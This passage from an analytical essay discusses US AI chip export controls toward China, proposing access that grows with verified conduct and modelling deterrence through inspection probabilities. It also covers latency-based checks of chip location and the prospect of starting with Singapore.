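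The sales that Beijing held up would have slightly reduced the United States' lead, and unlimited sales would have reduced it considerably. Supporters of the controls can welcome Beijing's refusal for preventing the smaller loss, but they should be less pleased that it also let Huawei keep customers it might have lost.

### Access that grows with verified conduct

In the sales to China, Washington decided how much hardware to offer, and Beijing could do little to earn more. Under a conditional scheme, such as Belfield's proposal to certify countries that regulate frontier AI, both sides would know in advance what conduct leads to what access. The Diffusion Rule's doubled cap was a small version of this. CSIS wanted to go further, with published requirements for moving up a tier and an intermediate tier for countries that tightened their own export controls.

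A scheme like this works only if cheating doesn't pay. Suppose that a country can gain G by breaking the rules, that inspectors would catch it with probability p, and that it would then lose future access worth L. It should keep to the rules if:

p × L > G

If future access is worth $100 billion to a country and cheating would gain it $20 billion, inspectors must catch more than 20 per cent of violations to deter it. A supplier that often changes its mind needs much better inspectors, because the country values the promised access less. If the country sees an even chance that Washington will cut it off whatever it does, the access is worth only $50 billion to it, and inspectors must catch more than 40 per cent. If it thinks the promise has less than a 20 per cent chance of lasting, even catching every violation would not deter it.

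Access that grows each year also helps, because it leaves more of the reward for later. Suppose the $100 billion is spread over ten years. With equal yearly amounts, $50 billion is left after five years, and inspectors must again catch 40 per cent. If the amounts rise steadily, about $73 billion is left, and inspectors need to catch only 28 per cent.

Some of the inspection is technically simple. The Diffusion Rule asked applicants to show they could prove their chips had not left the country, and gave response times from nearby servers as an example. A server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A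 slow reply doesn't show whether the chip has moved, since the network may just be busy.

It is easier to check where chips are than to check what they are doing, which conditions about conduct require, such as testing models before release or keeping chips away from the armed forces. Renting makes such checks easier than selling, because the owner of a data centre can see how much computing power a customer uses and can cut off access. The November rule already lets Chinese companies rent modest amounts abroad without a licence and apply for more. Washington could attach conditions to those licences and raise the amounts for companies that met them, but it has not published a scale for doing so.

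China would have its own objections. Its regulators raised possible tracking technology when they questioned Nvidia about the H20, so a chip that reports its location would confirm their suspicion. Beijing would also have to let foreigners inspect some of its most important laboratories, and it would probably ask for similar access to American ones.

Singapore would be an easier place to begin. It has offered to facilitate American checks, and it already tracks the chips in its own data centres. If Washington set out what Singapore had to do to come off the licence list, and removed it once it complied, other countries would have some evidence that good conduct is rewarded. But in late November four chip-security bills were awaiting a vote in Congress, and Okun and Viterale expected more restrictions, so even Singapore could not be sure that the terms would stay the same.
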